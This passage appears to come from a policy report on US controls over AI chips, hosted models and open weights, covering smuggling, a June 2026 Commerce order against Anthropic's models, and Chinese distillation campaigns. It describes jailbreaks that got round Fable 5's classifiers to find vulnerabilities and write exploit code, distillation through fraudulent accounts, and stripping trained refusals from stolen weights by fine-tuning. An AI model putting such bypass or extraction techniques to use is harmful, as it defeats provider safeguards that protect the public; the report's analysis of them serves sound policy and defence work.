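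The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend BIS's authority to the remote use of chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The administration then used its existing powers over goods to write a rule about the hardware.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if it knows they will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by using a subsidiary in Dubai.

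"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that data centres count together if their operators have linked them to work as one. The requirement also applies when an operator later gives such customers chips it first bought for somebody else. Operators that served such customers before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

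This threat works on an operator that wants more American chips, but one that has enough or can buy them elsewhere risks less. Morrison Foerster also considers the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so some operators may dispute them.

The other main change is that advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, whoever the data centre serves. BIS considers these five countries more likely than most to pass chips on, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The rule exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided that the shipments are reported, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore still fill a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while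 a Malaysian company has to apply for one.

The rule has two smaller exemptions. The data-centre requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. Some shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

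The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 country groups, which together include Vietnam, most of the Gulf and the embargoed states. India, Mexico and Nigeria are in none of these groups and are not among the five. A company in any of these three countries can buy tens of thousands of H100s without an American licence, as long as it has no parent company from China or another D:5 country and does not rent out too much of its capacity to companies that do. The diffusion rule would have given all three countries quotas.

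BIS also uses a chip regulation to put pressure on governments, warning that countries which "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system or new licence requirements.

### What China may buy

Advanced chips still need a licence for export to China, but in January 2026 BIS moved one class of them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The class covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall just inside these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

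The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) are commercial as well as military. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Chinese recipients must screen their remote users, and every shipment must first undergo testing in the United States. Applications to re-export the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

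The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these sales increase China's ability to develop frontier models and that the licence terms are hard to enforce. The screening condition, for example, requires a Chinese data centre to keep out users whom the US government distrusts but the Chinese government may favour.

Chip limits affect recipient states mostly indirectly. If Chinese developers get more chips, they can train better open models, and a ministry in a country that has never bought an H200 may be running one on its own servers a few months later. Tight controls on China would leave recipient states with weaker open models. This may well be the largest effect that chip limits have on what most governments can do with AI, though nobody has measured it.

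### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Tavenner's figure of hundreds of thousands diverted since the controls began is consistent with that range. Both figures are a poor guide to how many chips reach Iran or Russia, because China has more money and more willing middlemen than any embargoed recipient state.

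Court cases give a firmer minimum. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. At about $30,000 a chip, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips. Not every charge ends in a conviction, and officials may have stopped some of the shipments, but the sums are too large to involve only small consignments.

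The joint statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US authorities suspect of sending Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. It began as the foreign arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in March 2023. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports from company records that Megaspeed's total assets grew about ninetyfold in 2024, to almost $3 billion.

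The Commerce Department opened an investigation the same year. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises together that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that no verifiable evidence supports the media reports about it. Singapore's police looked into possible false declarations about servers and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, but found no offence. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

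Whatever the courts decide, the dates show that enforcement can be slow. Megaspeed had acquired most of its assets before its main supplier cut it off. The law was also unclear. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was a crime, but renting the same chips to a Chinese company in a third country was generally allowed until November 2026. Investigators therefore had to establish where each chip was and who owned it, although who was using it often mattered more.

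BIS is small for this work. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS itself, with writing the new rule. The rule puts much of the burden on chip sellers and data-centre operators, who must investigate their customers' owners. That costs the government little, but a seller has a financial reason not to investigate a buyer with $3 billion too closely.

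American agents could enter Megaspeed's offices because Singapore cooperated. They have no right to inspect a warehouse in Jakarta or São Paulo without the local government's agreement, and a government that refuses can hide a lot from them. In practice, then, controls at the source depend on the cooperation of the states that receive the chips, at least for stopping smuggling. The threat against countries that tolerate evasion is meant to secure this cooperation by putting their access to future chips at risk.

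### Enough chips to run a model, too few to train one

The next table converts the amounts in these rules into H100s and compares them with two uses. The first row assumes that the 64-chip minimum for Kimi K3 refers to H100s.

| Quantity | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Running Kimi K3 | 1 | 64 |
| Limit on renting to companies from D:5 countries | 12 | 760 |
| Diffusion rule: yearly orders per buyer outside the quota | 26.9 | 1,700 |
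| Diffusion rule: quota per country to the end of 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| A frontier training run with 100,000 chips | 1,580 | 100,000 |

Every limit in the table is far above what one copy of a good open model needs and below what a large frontier training run needs. Even the diffusion rule would have let a middle-tier country import enough chips to run almost 800 copies of Kimi K3. The officials who drafted these rules were trying to prevent rival training centres and deliberately left room for ordinary use.

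The rental limit constrains training. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, a leading open model at the end of 2024. That run would take five months on 760 chips of the same speed. If a company from an embargoed country had DeepSeek's skill and did not need many failed attempts first, it could therefore rent enough computing power, without triggering the new rule, to train a model that was good two years ago, but not one close to the current frontier.

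Splitting an order between suppliers also helps customers who run models more than those who train them. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and chips in unconnected data centres do this badly. Copies of a finished model can answer separate requests without communicating. A customer could rent 500 chips from each of four unrelated operators, stay under the limit at every one, and run some 30 copies of Kimi K3. Sanctions may separately forbid renting to a Russian or Iranian customer, but the operator has to find out who the customer is.

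Leakage has the same uneven effect. Suppose a government orders 20,000 smuggled chips and customs officers intercept 90% of them, which would be an extraordinary success. The remaining 2,000 are too few for a frontier training run but again enough to run 30 copies of the model. One copy needs 64 chips, which fit into eight ordinary servers, so the officers would have to intercept all but 63 of the 20,000 to keep that government from running any copies.

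The 2023 export limits are based partly on total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's arithmetic speed. That speed limits training, but memory speed often matters more when a model writes text, because the chip spends much of its time reading the weights from memory. Nvidia designed its H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. It has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory almost a fifth faster, which makes it the better chip for some kinds of inference. In response, the US government began to require licences for H20 sales to China in April 2025. The rule of January 2026 includes a memory limit for the same reason.

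Chip limits restrict large-scale inference. A state that wants AI agents to search thousands of foreign networks at once, or to read every message its citizens send, needs far more than 64 chips, and a shortage would force it to choose its targets. Newer models also tend to use more computing per answer when they reason through a hard problem. The controls can therefore reduce the scale of an embargoed state's harmful activities, but they are a poor way to prevent a first attack or a single biological weapons project that needs a model's help for a few weeks.

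The limits also mostly do not cover chips that are already installed. In its June 2026 guidance, BIS told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed its regulations that they did not have to stop using or servicing those chips.

### Huawei as the other supplier

Critics say the controls are self-defeating. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which funds Huawei's next generation of chips. A government in Southeast Asia that faces delays and conditions in Washington has a reason to buy from Huawei too. Once enough customers have switched, the United States loses both the sales and the ability to refuse them. SIA made a version of this argument when it warned that the diffusion rule risked undermining American leadership.

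Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. In September 2023, less than a year after the first chip rule, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. (Smaller numbers mean denser and usually better chips.) The controls were meant to keep Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, and CSIS treats the phone as the most dramatic proof that Washington had underestimated those factories. But analysts had already found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the rule existed. American restrictions may still have contributed to SMIC's progress, since sanctions on Huawei and SMIC go back to 2019 and 2020.

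The Chinese government also wants its own chip industry regardless of what the United States does. It set up a national fund to invest in one in 2014. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a weakened chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell there. If the government turns down American chips it could buy, looser export rules will not keep China dependent on them for long. The controls probably add to China's incentive to make its own chips, but that incentive would be strong without them.

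Huawei makes too few chips to support the second half of the argument, about other countries. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at a few percent of Nvidia's, which also leaves little to export. A recipient state that wanted 50,000 good chips and could not get them from Nvidia would find no other seller with that many to spare.

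A state that wants only a few thousand chips might be able to get them from China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, though her office soon withdrew the remarks. An order of that size is a small share of Huawei's output, and China might fill it for diplomatic reasons even while its own companies are short of chips. It would also be enough to run dozens of copies of a large open model. Also in May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could breach American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning may deter a bank that needs dollars, but it means much less to a government already under sanctions.

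The objection is therefore weak today for frontier training, where Nvidia has no real substitute, and stronger for running models, where the controls block little anyway. It will gain force if Huawei's output grows. American sales to China could make that happen sooner, since every H200 that a Chinese company buys may free an Ascend chip for a customer abroad. The five countries in the November rule are the most likely to test the objection by buying from Huawei. They now need American permission for chips that their own companies could buy freely the month before, and a thousand Huawei chips would be enough for much of what they want to do.

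## Limits on access to models that developers host

A government with no advanced chips can use a frontier model over the internet, so chip limits barely affect this kind of access. But the provider can end that access at any time.

### Refusing, watching and choosing customers

The simplest control is to refuse service to whole countries. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It also does not support access from Russia or Iran. Users can easily disguise their location, so the company looks for other signs, such as groups of accounts that share payment methods or send synchronized requests. It can then require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

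Providers also monitor customers' use with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the classifiers for Fable 5, then its strongest publicly available model, to block many harmless requests about software security along with the harmful ones. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. As a result, someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers usually gets only harmless help. Anthropic thinks no model can be completely immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards. It worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful tasks, but knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026.

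A provider can also keep a model from the public and give it to selected defenders first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and again in June with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

Estimates of how long this head start lasted differ. *Model Panic*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, puts it at weeks, because two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results from older open models on the same software. But Mythos's successes had already shown which programs contained serious flaws, which makes the flaws easier to find.

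A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China points to a lag of about five months, within the four to seven months that AISI gives for open models on cyber tasks. The report cites an American developer's finding that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview.

### The order of 12 June 2026

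Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on Friday afternoon to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export wherever it happens.

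Anthropic could not check users' nationalities on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers lost the best model but could still use older Claude models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds:

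- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers the order legally novel. Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the diffusion rule of January 2025 had covered only weights. It also treated a foreigner's use of the model over the internet as an export, although companies had concluded from BIS's earlier opinions on remote use that it was not. The order also applied worldwide, although the second ground concerns particular countries. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn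 the order. Commerce has since withdrawn the requirement, so a court may never decide whether Commerce had the power to impose it.

The order's security value depends on what the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the bypass gave Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies nothing they could not get from an unrestricted model.

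But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and three days after the release, officials could hardly know what else the bypass might allow. Briefly suspending access while someone checks is a sensible use of a power that exists only while a model stays on its provider's servers. The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend. An order limited to China and Russia would have matched the stated concern much better, although its targets could have connected through another country.

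Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

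By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. It had also promised government evaluators more early access to its strongest models. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first of these.

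The government also influenced a release without issuing an order. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed but called the limit a short-term step.

### How competitors and allies responded

Zhipu released an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, the day after the order, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". R Street puts the model within one percentage point of leading American ones at about a fifth of the price. Zhipu must have trained the model before the order, so the order gave the company publicity but wasn't why it built the model. The Japanese company Sakana AI offers Fugu, a system that coordinates several models and is designed to work around access restrictions. Sakana says Fugu matches Mythos and Fable.

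R Street argues that the order helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington can cut off their access. It doesn't say how many customers left, and 18 days may be too short for many to switch. Damage to foreign customers' trust is more plausible. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while cutting Britain off from the best models.

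Woodward and Rogoyski, who work in Britain, advise states without a frontier developer to run models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models as a fallback, share computing power with other countries and negotiate guarantees of access. They warn that the open-weight fallback is more exposed to political risk than people commonly assume.

### Copying a model through its answers

Every provider sells its models' answers, and another developer can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI has complained about this since early 2025. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) quoted a House committee's 2025 conclusion that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had created R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models.

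Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals and assume that Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns each ran for the full three months.

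| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, apparently to collect customers' conversations with those models. Alibaba's total is over five times the June figure for a partly overlapping period. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

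Anthropic's evidence for who sent the requests is fairly specific. It used network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It also matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But outsiders cannot check the underlying logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September.

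Nobody has shown publicly how much these exchanges improved the Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American models, and that American companies help supply the training data. Anthropic also says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extraction. It adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so Chinese successes do not prove that chip controls have failed. Measuring the contribution would require training the same models with and without the harvested answers, and only the Chinese companies could do that.

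China's Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' allegations about distillation groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but objects to fake accounts, stolen payment cards and use without permission.

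In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they published the article.

### What countermeasures achieve

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that by October the company had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The defences concentrate on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is especially useful for training. Customers now see a summary of this reasoning, and new accounts have fewer ways to recover the rest. Classifiers also look for attempts to extract it. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that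 Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

Anthropic also tested how well summarizing a model's reasoning protects against distillation. A model distilled from Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one distilled from summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning evidently helps, but the reported figures leave out the student model's score before distillation, so readers can't tell how much it still learned from the summaries.

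A 99% reduction would still leave a lot of material. If it applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million would remain. A 90% reduction would leave 15 million, nearly as many as in the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February combined.

Distillers can also switch to less protected models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, where it judged the safeguards weaker. Strict safeguards at one company therefore achieve little if a rival sells similar abilities with weaker safeguards. The rival has a financial reason to do so, because distillers pay for much of what they use. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning them away.

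A law could impose the same duties on every American provider. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. The government could also use the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had listed no company over distillation by October. A new listing would add little to the restrictions on Zhipu, which is already on the list.

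Distillation matters to recipient states even if they never try it themselves. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so abilities taken from a restricted American service can end up, without its safeguards, in a file that any government can download. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Blocking only dangerous questions will therefore not prevent this.

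### Theft of the weights

American politicians often call distillation theft. The House chairmen, writing about harvested answers, say Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. Stealing the weights would be much worse for the provider, because the thief would get the complete model at once, rather than an imitation after months of work, and could run it without the provider's knowledge. No such theft was publicly known as of December 2025.

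None of the controls on hosted access would work on a stolen copy. The thief would need no account, and the copy would keep running after an order like the one of June 2026. The classifiers that guard Fable 5 are separate systems, so a thief could run the model without them. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, stealing either would give the thief most of what Anthropic reserves for selected defenders. The only remaining safeguard would be the refusals trained into the model, which the thief could remove by fine-tuning.

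Chip limits would rarely stop a thief from running a stolen copy of a model, so preventing models from spreading this way depends almost entirely on the developer's security. A recipient state that could not breach that security might still get a copy from a better-equipped partner.

### How Chinese providers treat foreign customers

Chinese providers do more to attract foreign customers than to screen them out. Their models are available through routing services, which pass requests to many models and are popular in the United States and Europe. Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models and then extended it. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi wanted to use foreign developers' sessions to distill Claude. Governments that American companies refuse to serve can therefore often become customers of Chinese companies.

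That customer may end up using an American model anyway. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. One DeepSeek user whose requests reached Claude was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

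The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Some Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If both source states restricted their best hosted models, a government refused access would have to rely on resellers or on weights already in circulation.

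### Whom these limits bind

Hosted controls work best against people who will not go to much trouble for an answer. Anthropic's account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 describes criminals and state-linked hackers, but apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. This suggests that the stronger safeguards on those two models discourage misuse, although Anthropic can count only what it detects. Some of the criminals had stolen other customers' access keys, so even a perfect identity check on new accounts would have missed them.

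Banning a country from using a hosted model mostly stops those who cannot find a reseller. In a 30-day search, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have military or other harmful uses. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A sanctioned ministry that can pay such a reseller can still use the model, though less conveniently and reliably.

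Content safeguards are harder to avoid because they apply no matter who holds the account. One researcher who used a disguised connection to get help with risky work on bird flu had to rely on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the company's classifiers blocked the topic on stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. It also admits that its classifiers let through other biological work that could lead to either medicines or toxins, because they cannot detect a user's intent.

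Using a reseller also exposes a state's secrets. The reseller can keep a copy of each exchange, and the American provider can read the requests and pass what it learns to its own government. An intelligence service that wants to avoid this will prefer to run an open-weight model on its own machines, even a somewhat weaker one. Limits on access to hosted models are therefore most useful against states that need the best available model enough to accept the risk of surveillance.

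Restricting a model to named customers limits even capable states. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. A state without access must steal the weights, get into an approved organisation's systems, or wait for a comparable model, which took about five months to appear after Mythos Preview. The restriction also shuts out most defenders in recipient states. When the Commerce Department withdrew its order on 30 June, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and was still discussing its international partners' access with the US government.

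## Decisions to publish model weights in the United States and China

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can test, retrain or delay the model, or keep it on its own servers, and its government can try to order it to do any of these. Once the weights are public, controls at the source have almost no effect on the model's spread. In early 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta got some websites to take down copies, but anyone who wanted the model could still find it.

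In the United States, developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. Chinese developers also decide for themselves, but their government can overrule them, and since October 2026 it has required advance notice of some releases.

### American law leaves the choice to the developer

American export rules cover software and technical information as well as goods, but they exempt anything already "published". Information counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. A company that would need a licence to send unpublished weights to a laboratory in Tehran can therefore put them on the internet, where the same laboratory can download them.

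The exemption suits research papers, which lose most of their value if scientists need permission to share them. Because it is part of the Commerce Department's regulations, the department could probably narrow it without a new law. The department has already done this for some encryption software, which stays under the rules even after publication. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) reads the Export Control Reform Act as authorising controls on commercial AI, because the technology has both civilian and military uses, and treats open-source software as a complication. The diffusion rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights on the control list. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but left out published weights, and the Trump administration never enforced it.

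In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It wanted officials to measure marginal risk, the harm open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if a model crossed them.

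That advice depended on conditions that have since changed. Open models can now carry out simple network attacks by themselves, which strengthens the case for restriction. But the best open models are now Chinese, which weakens the case for restricting only American companies.

Current US policy favours publication. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan said that whether to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that open American models could become a standard around the world. Congress has considered stricter rules. In 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department explicit power over exports of AI systems, and in 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning exports of AI technology to China. Neither became law, and no federal statute requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. California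 came closest to regulating such releases in 2024, when the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The state's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but doesn't restrict which models they release.

### What the controls on encryption achieved

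The United States has tried to contain published code before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and companies could generally sell only weakened versions abroad, with 40-bit keys. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called PGP that offered much stronger encryption. Others put it on the internet and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case in 1996.

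The rules did not cover printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters also published the program's source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a later version of the program by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages. Two years later, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000.

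The controls did work on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 40-bit encryption abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of its encrypted messages in about eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. Ordinary foreign users had weak encryption for years, while anyone with a serious secret could use PGP. The controls were still harming defenders in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on the old export-grade keys.

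Published weights are likely to spread at least as easily as PGP did. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on one hard drive, though printing them in a book, as was done with PGP's source code, would take over 500 million pages. The chips needed to run the model are a bigger obstacle than any PGP users faced, but less so for a government ministry than for an individual.

The encryption precedent is more encouraging for controls that apply before publication. Foreign programmers could write their own encryption from mathematics already published in academic journals, which is why there were 805 rival products. A lone programmer cannot train a frontier model, and the companies that can have offices, bank accounts and government contracts to lose. Companies like these mostly obeyed the encryption rules. Such controls could work well if every company able to train a frontier model were subject to a government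 that wanted to impose them.

### Whether the Constitution protects weights

If the government tried to stop a release, American courts would probably start from rulings made during the fight over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued over the licence requirement. In 1999 a federal appeal panel agreed that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding. In 2000 a different appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

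In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it. The court held that the government may restrict a program because of what it does when someone runs it, as long as the restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

Weights are harder to defend as protected speech than source code, because people don't write them to communicate and can't read them as a programmer reads a program. But researchers do study and share them, and a requirement to get permission before publishing is the type of rule that American judges distrust most. No court has settled the question. Courts would probably be much more likely to uphold a narrow order against a model that had failed a safety test on biological weapons, with a short deadline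 and a right of appeal, than a licence requirement for every model above a certain size.

A court would also ask whether the rule reduces the harm. If anyone can download an equally dangerous Chinese model, the government will struggle to show that the rule does. China's release policy therefore affects which rules the American government could defend in American courts.

### Meta's move from open to hosted models

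For three years Meta was the most important American publisher of weights. After its first model leaked, it released Llama 2 in July 2023 for almost anyone to download. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and that July Meta published a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, which performed nearly as well as the best closed models at the time.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that keeping models closed would hurt American companies and allies more than China, because Chinese spies could steal a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive. He also had commercial reasons to publish weights, since Meta earned its money from advertising and lost few sales by giving a model away. He did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model either.

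Meta's policy changed gradually. In April 2025 it published two Llama 4 models but kept back the largest, Behemoth, which it had previewed. In July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in the family that replaced Llama, as a hosted model, and said it hoped to open later versions. A government that wanted to run a general-purpose Meta model on its own servers in the summer of 2026 would have had to use Llama 4, which was then more than a year old.

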